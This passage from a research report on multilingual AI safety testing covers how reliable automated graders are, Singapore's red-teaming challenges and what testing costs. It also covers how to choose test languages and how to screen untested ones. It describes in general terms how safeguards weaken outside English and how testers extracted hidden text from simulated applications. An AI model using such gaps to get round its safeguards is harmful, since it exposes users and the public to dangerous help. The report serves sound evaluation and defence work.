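| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Whether an answer is safe | Kappa: Hindi 0.69, Bengali 0.67, Kannada 0.63 |
| *BabelSafe* | Whether an answer breaks a given safety rule | 69.5% to 75.0% in 13 language settings |

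The differences between languages are small. Even the seven-point gap between English and Hindi in the first row disappears when near misses on the five-point scale get partial credit. The type of harm mattered more. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found a kappa of 0.71 for plainly harmful instructions and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts.

Some of the remaining disagreement is between human graders. In BabelSafe, ten native speakers judged each sampled answer. Their majority verdict matched the machine's label 82.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% for individual verdicts. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test for South-East Asia, human annotators largely agreed on clearly safe and clearly harmful material but often disagreed on culturally sensitive cases. They also agreed less about answers than about prompts.

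There is much less evidence for low-resource languages. Nawal and colleagues had native speakers check the grader in English, Chinese and Hindi, but not in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole. For those four, they machine-translated the answers into English and had the grader judge them again. The two verdicts matched in between 72.4% and 94.7% of cases, depending on the language and test. This shows how consistent the grader is, but it could be wrong both times.

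Automated graders also disagree more in these languages. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same answers from a small open model. They counted 305 and 307 safe answers in English, but 88 and 111 in Swahili. Much of the difference came from answers too poor to classify. GPT-4o counted 94 of these in Swahili and none in English.

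A grader that only labels answers "harmful" or "not harmful" doesn't separate refusals from failed answers. Nawal and colleagues used automated checks to sort the "not harmful" answers that four small models gave when told to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40% were real refusals, while 51.5% cited language difficulties or were useless. A developer that counted all of these answers as safe would be treating poor language ability as evidence of safety.

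Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested automated graders on tasks unrelated to safety. They gave five models correct answers in 25 languages, with up to 20 languages per task, and asked whether each answer was right. The verdicts should have been the same in every language, but average kappa, a measure of agreement, was only about 0.3, and consistency was worst in low-resource languages. That figure understates the graders' consistency, because kappa can be very low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers but had a kappa of 0.14. Still, on maths problems even GPT-4o rejected about 15% of correct answers. These models are now old, and nobody has published the same test on current ones.

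Researchers often use automated graders without checking their accuracy, even in safety work. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used automated graders across languages. In 23 of them, the researchers had compared the grader with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. Only four of the 33 papers concerned safety or toxic content, and three of those four had no such check in any language.

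### How a weak grader makes a language look safer

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in each of two languages, and 100 answers in each language are unsafe, a true failure rate of 10%. An automated grader never flags a safe answer by mistake, but it catches 90% of the unsafe answers in the first language and only 60% in the second. The measured failure rates are then 9% and 6%, so the model looks a third safer in the second language even though the true rates are equal.

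The grader's overall agreement with people barely reflects this. It grades 990 of the 1,000 answers correctly in the first language and 960 in the second. A developer could truthfully report 96% agreement for a grader that misses two in five unsafe answers. The share of unsafe answers it catches in each language is the more useful figure. A rate of 60% is plausible, since the grader in the institutes' ten-language exercise caught fewer than half of the unacceptable Japanese answers.

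A native speaker can correct the error without grading every answer. In the second language, the grader passed 940 answers, including 40 unsafe ones it missed. If the speaker checks a random 200 of the 940, she will find about eight or nine unsafe answers. That is about 4.3%, which implies 40 missed among all 940. Adding the 60 that the grader caught gives 100 unsafe answers, which matches the true rate of 10%. In the first language, a check of 200 would find about two, which implies ten missed and again a total of 100.

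Real graders also raise false alarms. In a check of 300 answers in ten languages for *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation*, GPT-4o called 150 unsafe and people called 136 unsafe. The speaker should therefore also check a sample of the flagged answers. The corrected failure rate is then

*r* = *m*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *m*)*g*

where *m* is the share of answers the grader flags, *f* is the share of flagged answers that the speaker finds safe, and *g* is the share of passed answers that she finds unsafe.

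When the speaker checks 200 answers in the second language with the automated grader's help, the margin of error is about three percentage points. If she graded 200 random answers without it, the margin would be about four. So even a grader that misses 40% of failures lets her make a more precise estimate from the same number of answers.

The method requires more checks when failures are rare. If the speaker finds nothing wrong in 200 passed answers, up to about 1.5% of all passed answers could still be unsafe. That is three times the overall failure rate Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1 on claude.ai. Lowering the limit to 0.3% would take about 1,000 checks in each language.

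*Challenges and Recommendations* advises researchers to have people grade at least a small subset of answers in low-resource languages and to report statistical confidence. For *Component Translation*, human reviewers graded 185 of about 6,800 answers. Both automated graders agreed with the reviewers more on whether the model had refused than on whether it had given unsafe help. A developer can therefore trust automated counts of refusals somewhat more than automated counts of harmful answers.

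### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

Singapore has run the largest public experiments with native speakers as testers. In November and December 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought 54 experts in language, culture and society from nine Asian countries to Singapore, and another 308 people took part online. They tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, for stereotypes in English and the testers' own languages.

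Before the event, participants from each country chose the kinds of bias that mattered most there. India added caste, South Korea physical appearance and Vietnam age. Testers had to write as ordinary users, not attackers, and earned more points for getting a biased answer with fewer prompts. In the half-day contest in Singapore, they flagged 2,209 answers, and trained annotators confirmed 1,335 of them. Testers got 86.1% of the confirmed answers with a single prompt.

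The annotators upheld 67.2% of the flagged answers in regional languages and 49.2% in English. IMDA took this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but these percentages aren't failure rates, because nobody counted the answers that testers didn't flag. An annotator from each country also graded the regional-language answers, while staff linked to IMDA graded the English ones. A Singaporean grader may have rejected some English examples because she didn't recognise a Korean or Thai stereotype.

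IMDA called annotation "the most difficult aspect of this project". Suitable annotators were hard to find and train, they ran short of time, and many disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful" in borderline cases. The agency plans to turn the results into automated tests.

The second round, described in IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), avoided much of the grading problem. In January 2026, more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to make simulated AI applications reveal private data. Each application held a hidden piece of text, and a tester succeeded by submitting it. A program can check the submitted text as easily in Lao as in English. Machines translated the tasks, and the partner institutes reviewed the translations.

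IMDA sorted the attempts into four types. Three succeeded more often in regional languages, by 1, 11 and 31 percentage points, and the fourth succeeded less often, by 11 points. The same people attempted the same seven tasks in both languages, so practice in one may have helped them in the other. The most useful result for planning tests was that the Vietnamese team's approach worked quickly in Vietnamese but much less well in other languages, such as Malay, so hiring good testers in one language won't reveal the weaknesses in neighbouring languages.

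### Samiksha and AILuminate

Samiksha, the Indian health test, divides the work between people and software. Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* lists Karya, an Indian organisation that collects language data, as a partner. According to *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), community members help decide what to ask, how to build the test and how to score the answers. Software can then apply the scoring to many models. The community's work can be reused only for the subject it covers, so a test of health advice reveals little about how models handle fraud.

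AILuminate, the safety test from the consortium MLCommons, is much larger, with over 24,000 prompts per language, half of them secret. A group of specially tuned models grades the replies. MLCommons has still been slow to add languages. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that French, Chinese and Hindi versions would arrive in early 2025. The French version did, but in May 2025 MLCommons had only a proof of concept in Chinese and had just found an Indian partner to develop the Hindi test (MLCommons, 2025). Its website still describes Hindi as in development.

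For its next languages, MLCommons is writing prompts for each culture instead of relying on translation. Its *Expanding AILuminate* describes a pilot set of over 7,000 prompts, combining text and images, for several Asian languages. Native speakers are validating the prompts, and MLCommons is adapting its categories of harm to each region.

AILuminate is also partly protected against weak graders because most of its grades compare a model with a reference system in the same language. If a model fails 10% of the time, the reference fails 5% of the time and the grader misses 40% of each one's failures, the measured rates are 6% and 3%. The model still fails twice as often as the reference, so its grade doesn't change. But the missed failures would mislead anyone who compared the 6% with a rate in another language or relied on the top grade, which requires a measured failure rate below 0.1%.

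### Why biology and cyberattack tests are hardest to staff

Biological weapons tests need native-speaking scientists whom a developer can trust, and in some languages there may be very few. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2,000 Hausa speakers have the right training in microbiology. If one in 20 wants the work and one in five of those passes a security check, all the world's developers and institutes would have to share 20 people. Many will have studied in English and may not know how a less educated Hausa speaker would describe laboratory equipment.

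Automation helps least with chemical and biological harms. In *Component Translation*, the model that checked prompts returned no verdict on 117 of 2,205, 105 of which concerned these harms. Only three of the 17 chemical and biological requests made it into the final analysis. The model's own safeguards may have blocked the others. A developer can switch off such safeguards in its own grader, but outside researchers usually can't.

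Grading is easier for cyberattacks than for biology. A program can check whether an agent broke into a simulated network, and computer code is the same whatever language the user writes in, so the tester mainly has to find out whether the model will help when someone asks in Hausa. No program can safely check whether biological instructions would work, so an expert has to read them. Both subjects still need skilled people to look for ways around the safeguards. Singapore had to train its testers before they could begin, even though their task was much simpler than an advanced cyberattack.

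### What a developer can automate now

Software can already run prompts in any language it can translate, and can check outcomes that don't depend on judgement, such as whether a hidden text appeared. It can also search a hundred or more languages for signs of weak safeguards. Translation errors will produce some false leads, but a person can check the leads before anyone acts on them. The search will also miss some real weaknesses, so a clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe in that language.

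In languages such as Korean and Hindi, an automated grader can also mark most answers about clear-cut harms, as long as native speakers check a few hundred of them per language, or more when failures are rare. The speakers need to repeat this check when the developer changes the grader or releases a model that writes very differently.

Nobody has yet shown that automated grading in Igbo or Lao is reliable enough to use without much more human checking. In every language, people with local knowledge still have to write the questions about local harms and settle the borderline cases, and an expert has to judge the biology answers. A developer that can hire only one Igbo speaker for a week should have her write questions and read the answers the automated grader passed, and should use software for most of the translation.

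## What testing costs and how to choose among thousands of languages

One Igbo speaker can do only a small part of a full safety test in a week. The number of testers a developer needs depends mainly on how low a failure rate it wants to demonstrate.

If a model fails on a share *p* of harmful prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* prompts can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 prompts with no failures. This assumes the prompts are a random sample of what people might ask, but written tests never fully meet that assumption.

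### An illustrative estimate

Anthropic's tests of single harmful requests cover 16 policy areas. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each would take 300 prompts per area, or 4,800 in total. If a native speaker spends three minutes grading each answer, the grading would take 240 hours per language, or six weeks of full-time work. The pay in this table assumes $16 an hour, the rate in *MuBench* (2025), a test of models' abilities in 61 languages.

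| Languages | Answers to grade | Hours | Graders' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 | 240 | $3,840 |
| 7 | 33,600 | 1,680 | $26,880 |
| 100 | 480,000 | 24,000 | $384,000 |
| 7,000 | 33.6 million | 1.68 million | $26.9 million |

The estimate of three minutes per answer is a guess. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), trained assessors took a median of 5 minutes to judge the quality of each translated passage between English and Russian, and professional translators took 14. An earlier project in the same two languages reported about 68 seconds. At those speeds, 4,800 answers would take from 91 to 1,120 hours. Deciding whether medical advice is dangerous is a different job, but it probably isn't much quicker.

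The 300 prompts per area are also a minimum, because they are enough only if the model fails on none of them. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 is well within the 1% limit and has a 74% chance of getting through 300 prompts without a failure. But its chance of getting through all 16 areas without one is under 1%. If the tester sees one failure in an area, she needs about 474 prompts there in total to support the same claim.

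A developer could save money by aiming for a failure rate below 1% overall instead of in each area. That takes 300 prompts and 15 hours per language, or 1,500 hours for 100 languages. But each area would then have only about 19 prompts, and the model could fail on up to 15% of self-harm requests, for example, without the tester seeing a failure. The national institutes' ten-language exercise, which Vij and colleagues describe, fell between these two approaches. It used 100 prompts on violent crime, so even a perfect result would not have ruled out a failure rate of 3%.

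### What people charge

Published prices for translation vary widely. *LoraxBench* (2025), a test in 20 Indonesian languages, paid a professional vendor about $0.80 per sentence for translation and $0.30 for review. At those rates, translating and reviewing 4,800 one-sentence prompts would cost about $5,280 per language.

Prices per word give higher totals. *TransLaw* (2025) reports that the American Translators Association recommends charging at least $0.12 a word. At 20 words per prompt, translating the 4,800 prompts would cost $11,520. *A French Version of the OLDI Seed Corpus* (2025) estimated that a professional translation of 136,656 words would cost around €50,000. At that rate, the 4,800 prompts would cost about €35,000. The team decided to correct machine translations instead and save the money for France's regional languages. Machine translation alone costs far less. *A Shared Geometry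 of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports 79,500 translations of maths problems for under $50.

Some languages need more than one version of a test. In Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese, people use one form of the language with friends and another with parents, teachers or strangers, and *LoraxBench* required translations in both. A teenager might ask a chatbot about drugs in the casual form, so a test in only the formal one could miss how the model would answer.

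Running the model is cheap by comparison. Kanepajs and colleagues paid 0.56 cents per reply in 2024, so 4,800 replies would cost about $27. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had models play dialogue games in 30 languages, and the median language other than English cost 31% more to run than English.

At Indonesian translation prices and with one grader paid $16 an hour, a full test costs $9,120 per language. A more careful developer would add 4,800 harmless prompts to catch needless refusals and have three people grade every answer. That raises the cost to $33,600.

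Neither figure includes management. Azime and colleagues needed 45 people for ten African languages: 30 annotators, ten language coordinators, three "meta-annotators" and two administrative assistants. They trained the annotators and gave them trial tasks before the main work began. A model can't always replace human graders. When the team tried Claude Fable 5 as a grader, it failed or refused to judge 71% of the cases involving unsafe prompts in African languages.

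An outside team of expert red-teamers spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. At an assumed $200 an hour, the same work would cost $14,800 per language. That is more than the basic test's translation and grading combined, and it would cover only one subject.

### Money compared with people

A developer of frontier models can afford these sums. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reports a projected operating profit for Anthropic of $559 million in the second quarter of 2026. The basic test in 100 languages would cost $912,000, less than 0.2% of that profit, and the more careful one $3.4 million, or 0.6%. If Anthropic kept releasing a model every ten weeks, it would pay for grading about five times a year but could reuse many of the translations.

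Academic researchers have much less to spend. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* estimates that the multilingual benchmarks it reviewed from 2021 to 2024 cost more than $11 million in total, assuming $0.10 per example. That would pay for the basic 100-language test about 12 times. A company that says it can't afford to test in more than seven languages therefore needs to explain which part of the test is so expensive.

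A shortage of people is the more convincing excuse. To finish 240 hours of grading in two weeks, a developer needs three full-time graders in each language, or 300 for 100 languages. Translators, at least, seem to be available. For *Omnilingual MT* (2026), outside vendors found professional translators for 109 low-resource languages. The translators could work from any of eight languages, including Swahili, Indonesian and Hindi. A developer with prompts only in English would have fewer translators to choose from, unless it first paid for a good Swahili or Hindi version.

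The cost estimate is unrealistic beyond a few hundred languages. Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?* counts 7,164 languages in use and describes roughly 40% of them as endangered, often with fewer than 1,000 users. At the prices above, testing 7,000 languages would cost about $64 million, which a large company could pay. But the company couldn't find three trained graders in a language with 200 elderly speakers, and it would be strange to ask those speakers to spend two weeks reading about bomb-making.

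### Which languages people speak and use

A fairly short list of languages reaches a large share of the world's population.

| Most widely spoken native languages | Share of people who speak one natively |
|---|---|
| 10 | 38% |
| 23 | Just over half |
| 50 | 58% to 68% |
| 100 | 63% to 88%, probably about 75% |
| 200 | Over 88% |

The shares for 50 and 100 languages are estimates, and their lower limits come from two facts. Twenty-nine languages have at least 50 million native speakers each and together account for about 55% of people. A Wikipedia list based on Ethnologue's 2019 edition has 90 languages with at least 10 million. The last row comes from Google Arts & Culture, which ranks languages by total speakers, not just native speakers.

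Some researchers choose the languages with the most speakers. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) tests models in the 100 most spoken languages and uses machine translation where no human translation exists. Choosing by number of speakers is easy to check, but the list depends on whether second-language speakers are counted. Swahili has about 4 million native speakers and 91 million second-language speakers, while Nigerian Pidgin has 5 million native speakers and 116 million second-language speakers. A list based on native speakers would leave out both, even though a model's answers in Swahili could affect nearly 100 million people.

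According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest as a share of all users since July 2023.

A list of test languages based on past traffic goes out of date. A developer that chose its test languages by their traffic in 2023 would probably have left out Burmese, even though its use was growing quickly. *SEA-SafeguardBench* tested 20 models as safety classifiers in seven South-East Asian languages, and they did worst in Burmese and Tamil.

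OpenAI also classifies each user by the language they use in most of their messages. Someone in Almaty who writes mostly in Russian for work, but in Kazakh about her marriage, is counted as a Russian-language user. The figures exclude people under 18 and cover only individual plans, so they would be a poor guide to which languages a child safety test needs.

### Weighting languages by their speakers

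A developer that ranks languages only by size will always put the largest first, but it may also want to give small languages some weight. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a formula that allows this:

*d* = *n*<sup>*τ*</sup> / Σ *n*<sup>*τ*</sup>

Here *n* is a language's number of speakers, *d* is its share of the total weight, and Σ means the sum over all languages. The exponent *τ* (the Greek letter tau) sets how much size matters. At *τ* = 1, every speaker counts equally. At *τ* = 0, every language counts equally, however few people speak it. For three languages with 900, 90 and 10 million speakers, the weights are:

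| *τ* | 900 million | 90 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Dividing the testing budget in these proportions would be a mistake, because showing a failure rate below 1% takes as many prompts in Icelandic as in Mandarin, however many people speak each language. With 1,000 hours and *τ* = 1, the largest language would get 900 hours, nearly four times what the basic test needs, and the smallest would get 10.

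The weights are more useful for deciding which language to work on next. Blasi and colleagues multiply each language's weight by how well a technology works in it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and add up the results. Improving the technology in one language therefore raises the total by that language's weight times the size of the improvement. For safety, if the aim is to eliminate failures, that means ranking languages by *n*<sup>*τ*</sup> times the failure rate.

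Suppose the model fails on 1% of harmful prompts in the largest of the three languages, 5% in the middle one and 20% in the smallest. At *τ* = 1, the scores are 9, 4.5 and 2, so the largest language comes first. At *τ* = 0.5, the scores are 0.30, 0.47 and 0.63, and the order reverses.

When Blasi and colleagues applied this method to tasks such as translation and question answering, *τ* = 1 favoured Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Intermediate values favoured languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers but poor language technology. Values close to 0 favoured the languages of very small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. These results are from 2021 and don't concern safety, so they show how the formula works but not which languages a developer should test today.

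Someone still has to choose *τ*. A person who wants to protect individuals equally would choose 1, and a person who wants to protect language communities equally would choose 0. Many people would accept 0.5 as a compromise, though it is hard to think of a principle that gives exactly that value.

### Starting with the worst-served

Another approach is to judge a model only by the language in which it does worst. In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) consider how to choose between two models when each is better in some languages. Most researchers compare average scores. Choudhury and Deshpande recommend choosing the model whose lowest score is higher, a rule they base on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice.

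Suppose one model answers safely 99%, 99% and 85% of the time in three languages, and another 94%, 94% and 90%. The first has the better average, at 94.3% against 92.7%. But the second ranks higher if models are compared by their worst language, at 90% against 85%.

The argument for judging a model by its lowest score in any language rests on two principles. First, a model that scores at least as well as another in every language is at least as good overall. Second, if two models' scores differ in only two languages, and one model's scores in those languages both lie between the other's, the model with the closer scores is better. Under some technical conditions, these principles imply that the best model is the one whose lowest score is highest. Unlike a demand for equal scores, this rule never favours making a model worse in English just to close the gap.

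Choudhury and Deshpande wrote about choosing models, but a developer can also use the rule to choose test languages, by testing first in those where it expects the model to be least safe. The rule ignores the number of people affected, so a small improvement in a language with 500 speakers would come before a large one in Bengali. The developer would also have to know which language is worst before testing it, so in practice it needs to run a cheap search across many languages first.

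### Sampling for variety

To learn how a model behaves in languages it won't test, a developer should choose test languages that differ from each other. Researchers often take one from each of several language families (groups of languages with a common ancestor). *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) shows the limits of this method. The study used Grambank, a database of grammatical features in 2,467 language varieties. For 32% of the languages, the one with the most similar grammar belonged to a different family. Families also vary in size, from more than 1,000 languages in Niger-Congo to only one in Basque's family.

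Ploeger and colleagues measure the distance between languages directly. They convert Grambank's entries into 209 yes-or-no features and count how many differ between two languages, scaling up the count when some entries are missing. The distance is the square root of the result. If both languages have entries for 150 features and differ on 30 of them, the distance is √(30 × 209/150), or about 6.5. An algorithm then picks a set of languages that are far apart.

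Differences in grammar may have little to do with safety, since two languages with similar grammar can have very different scripts, amounts of training data and local harms. But the method works with any measure of distance. A developer that already had safety results in 40 languages could use the differences between those results instead, and avoid spending its budget on languages in which the model nearly always fails on the same prompts.

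A random sample is better for estimating how many languages have a problem, because nobody chose the languages in it for being unusual. But a random sample has to be fairly large to be reliable, and ten languages picked at random would probably include none that many people use with a chatbot.

### Why the two risks need different arithmetic

Harm to speakers adds up across languages. If *q* is the number of risky questions people ask in a language and *f* is the model's failure rate there, the total number of bad answers is Σ *qf*. Misuse depends on the language where the model's safeguards are weakest, so the relevant number is the highest rate of dangerous help in any language.

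Take the three languages with 900, 90 and 10 million speakers again, and suppose that every speaker asks one risky question. With failure rates of 1%, 5% and 20%, the model gives 9 million, 4.5 million and 2 million bad answers. The developer has time to lower the failure rate to 1% in only one of the two weaker languages. Fixing the middle language prevents 3.6 million bad answers, while fixing the smallest prevents 1.9 million, so a developer who wants to protect speakers should fix the middle one. But an attacker trying to misuse the model could still use the language with a 20% failure rate. Fixing that language instead would lower the highest failure rate to 5%.

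Choudhury and Deshpande prove a result that connects misuse to the worst-off-first rule. If an opponent can set the weights of the languages after seeing a model's scores, the opponent will put all the weight on the language with the lowest score. The safest choice is then the model with the highest minimum score, which is also the choice Rawls's principle recommends. The rule is therefore reasonable as a defence against attackers, even though it seems too extreme as a matter of fairness.

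For misuse, though, the developer should count only the unsafe answers that give usable help. If 20% of answers in the smallest language are unsafe but only one in ten of those is clear enough to follow, the rate of usable help is 2%. If 5% of answers in the middle language are unsafe and nine in ten of those are usable, the rate is 4.5%, which makes the middle language the weaker point.

### Ten languages under five rules

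Suppose a developer has 24 languages to choose from and can afford the basic test in ten, which would take 2,400 hours of grading and cost about $91,000. The numbers of native speakers here are real or close estimates, but the failure rates are invented.

| Assumed failure rate | Languages (millions of native speakers) |
|---|---|
| 1% | Mandarin (988), Spanish (487), English (372), Portuguese (252), Russian (145), Japanese (124), French (76) |
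| 3% | Hindi (347), Bengali (232), Turkish (86), Vietnamese (86), Egyptian Arabic (83), Korean (82), Indonesian (78) |
| 10% | Punjabi (156), Telugu (83), Hausa (58), Bhojpuri (53), Yoruba (48), Amharic (39), Swahili (4) |
| 20% | Maltese (0.6), Irish (0.2), North Sami (0.02) |

If every native speaker of the 24 languages asks one risky question, the model gives about 99 million bad answers in total. The next table shows how many of those answers are in the ten languages each rule selects, and the highest failure rate among the languages left out. Where Turkish and Vietnamese tie for tenth place, the table includes Turkish.

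| Rule | Languages selected | Bad answers in them | Highest failure rate left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most native speakers | Mandarin, Spanish, English, Hindi, Portuguese, Bengali, Punjabi, Russian, Japanese, Turkish | 59 million | 20% |
| Speakers times failure rate (*τ* = 1) | Punjabi, Hindi, Mandarin, Telugu, Bengali, Hausa, Bhojpuri, Spanish, Yoruba, Amharic | 76 million | 20% |
| The same with *τ* = 0.5 | Punjabi, Telugu, Hausa, Bhojpuri, Yoruba, Amharic, Hindi, Bengali, Mandarin, Turkish | 74 million | 20% |
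| Worst-served first | Maltese, Irish, North Sami, Punjabi, Telugu, Hausa, Bhojpuri, Yoruba, Amharic, Swahili | 44 million | 3% |
| Largest language in each of ten families | Mandarin, Spanish, Japanese, Turkish, Vietnamese, Egyptian Arabic, Telugu, Korean, Indonesian, Yoruba | 42 million | 20% |

Taking failure rates into account replaces half of the first list, swapping English, Portuguese, Russian, Japanese and Turkish for Telugu, Hausa, Bhojpuri, Yoruba and Amharic. Lowering *τ* from 1 to 0.5 then changes only one language. At least with these numbers, a developer would gain more from roughly estimating how often its model fails in each language than from debating *τ* at length. The choice of *τ* matters again near 0, where the list becomes the same as if the worst-served languages were chosen first.

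The choice of languages also depends on how speakers are counted. Swahili is on neither weighted list because it has so few native speakers, but it would be on the *τ* = 1 list if second-language speakers were counted.

The family rule does badly on both measures, as expected, because it is designed for learning about other languages. It selects Spanish to represent all of Indo-European and so leaves out Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi, which together have over 700 million native speakers.

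The invented failure rates are higher for languages with less text online, a pattern that may not hold for the newest models. Hakimov and colleagues found that commercial models still outperformed others even in languages with about 10,000 times less public web text. If the true failure rates were the same in every language, both weighted lists would be identical to the first. A developer should therefore run a cheap automated search across all 24 languages before deciding which ones its graders will cover.

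A developer can also combine several criteria. Azime and colleagues chose their ten African languages by weighing the number of speakers, the amount of text online, the variety of grammar and region, earlier datasets and whether they could find qualified annotators. Here, a developer could test Maltese, Irish and North Sami, and give the other seven places to the languages with the most expected bad answers. Those ten languages would account for 62 million bad answers, and the highest failure rate among the untested languages would be 10%. But including the three small languages would leave out Spanish, Yoruba and Amharic, which together account for over 13 million bad answers. The developer might do better to use those three places to protect speakers and look for misuse with a broad, shallow search, as the Frontier Model Forum's tiers and wider adversarial testing would allow.

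## What to do about languages that were not tested

A developer that tests ten of those 24 languages still has to decide what its model should do in the other 14, and in the thousands that weren't candidates. It has six main options and can combine several of them.

| Option | What it costs speakers | Effect on harm to speakers | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as usual | A risk of unknown size | Only what carries over from tested languages | Only what carries over |
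| Warn the user | Very little | Helps people who can switch languages or check the answer | None |
| Limit risky topics | Useful answers on those topics | Prevents bad answers if the system recognises the topic | Helps with weapons and cyberattacks, on the same condition |
| Translate into a tested language, then screen | Some delay and some wrongly blocked messages | Catches obvious harms, misses local ones | Probably the largest benefit for the cost |
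| Withhold the language | The whole product | Prevents this model's bad answers, but people may turn to a worse one | Closes one route if the block works |
| Release and monitor | The harm done before anyone notices | Works for frequent failures | Weak, because one success may be enough |

The best argument for releasing as usual is that safety training partly carries over between languages. In the European training experiment, English-only training carried over well on average but much less well to Slovenian. A developer that relies on this without testing Lao is assuming that Lao will be more like the average than like Slovenian.

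### Supported languages and warnings

In the documents for its open Llama models, Meta separated the languages it supported from those the models only understood. *Llama 3.3 70B*, the card for a model from December 2024, lists English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai as supported. Meta warned that the model might also write in languages that didn't meet its "performance thresholds for safety and helpfulness", and strongly discouraged developers from using it for conversation in those languages without further training and controls. Under the terms in *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, developers who added a language were responsible for the model's safe use in that language.

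Meta kept this policy for Llama 4 in April 2025. According to Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, the model's initial training included 200 languages, but Meta supported 12 of them, leaving about 188 unsupported.

Meta deserves credit for tying "supported" to a safety standard, which many language lists don't do. But the policy did nothing about misuse, and it passed the safety work for other languages to people with far less money. A small company in Vientiane that wanted to build a Lao chatbot on Llama would have had the advantage of knowing Lao, but it would have had to do the safety training that Meta hadn't done.

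In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as the model behind its own chatbot, Meta AI, so Meta is now the developer that has to add the controls. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes refusals on dangerous topics, systems to detect persistent misuse and monitoring of suspicious users over time. Meta relied on these safeguards to release the model, because without them it couldn't rule out that the model would give serious help with chemical or biological weapons. For the next version, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) extends that concern to cyberattacks. Whether a Lao speaker could get such help therefore depends on how well the safeguards work in Lao. Muse Spark's summary scorecards give figures by subject, not by language.

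A warning in a model card also doesn't reach the person asking the question. Anthropic's published remark that "output quality varies by language" has the same problem and is too vague to help an Irish speaker decide whether to switch to English before asking about a drug dose. A useful warning would appear in the chat, in the user's language, when the question is risky. It might say that nobody has tested the model's medical answers in Irish and suggest asking again in English. Developers who publish a list of supported languages, as California now requires, already know which languages need such a warning.

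Warning users that answers in an untested language might be wrong would take almost no effort, but it would mainly help people who can get advice elsewhere. A Chichewa speaker with no English and no doctor nearby would learn that a medical answer might be wrong but have no way to get a better one.

### Screening in a tested language

A developer can also translate each message from an untested language into English and run its English classifiers on the translation. If they find nothing dangerous, the model answers the original message. The developer then translates and screens the reply in the same way.

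This approach can help whether the weakness is in the model or in the classifiers, which the Frontier Model Forum considers an open question. It replaces a classifier that works poorly in Lao and adds a check on a model that refuses too few harmful requests in Lao.

How much it helps to translate requests into English before classifying them depends on the translation. If the danger is still recognisable after translation in 80% of harmful requests, and the English classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches 76% (0.80 × 0.95). A classifier that works directly on Lao might catch only 50%. If the developer blocked whatever either classifier flagged, and their errors were independent, the system would catch 88%. In practice, both would probably miss some of the same requests because of slang, so the combined rate would be between 76% and 88%.

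Screening the reply matters most for misuse. If a model explains something dangerous in clear Lao, translation software can probably translate the explanation. If the software can't handle the language, the developer could ask the model itself to translate, and a model that can't translate a request is unlikely to answer it usefully. This reasoning is plausible, but a developer should test it before relying on it, because a model may translate a request badly and still answer it well enough to be dangerous.

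This screening would block some harmless messages from ordinary speakers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are dangerous and the system catches 76 of them. If it also flags 2% of the harmless ones, it blocks another 198, so more than seven in ten blocked messages are harmless. Clumsy translations could cause it to block even more harmless messages. Screening would also miss harms that English classifiers don't cover, such as the Thai insult "Kalaland", and it can't improve a poor answer about tuberculosis.

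A blunter option is for the developer to block a risky topic entirely in an untested language, including harmless questions. This is reasonable for biological weapons, since few people other than microbiologists need detailed answers about dangerous pathogens. It would be a bad choice for health, because people who can't see a doctor would lose some of the most valuable answers a chatbot can give them.

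A chatbot should still respond when a user brings up suicide or self-harm in an untested language. A native speaker could write a short message with a local helpline, which the chatbot would show whenever it recognised the subject. At the translators' recommended minimum of $0.12 a word, a 300-word message costs $36 per language, or $7,200 for 200 languages. Someone would also have to find the helplines and check that they still answer, and some countries have none. Even with this extra work, the messages are affordable for a developer that can't pay for 240 hours of grading in Lao.

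### Withholding a language

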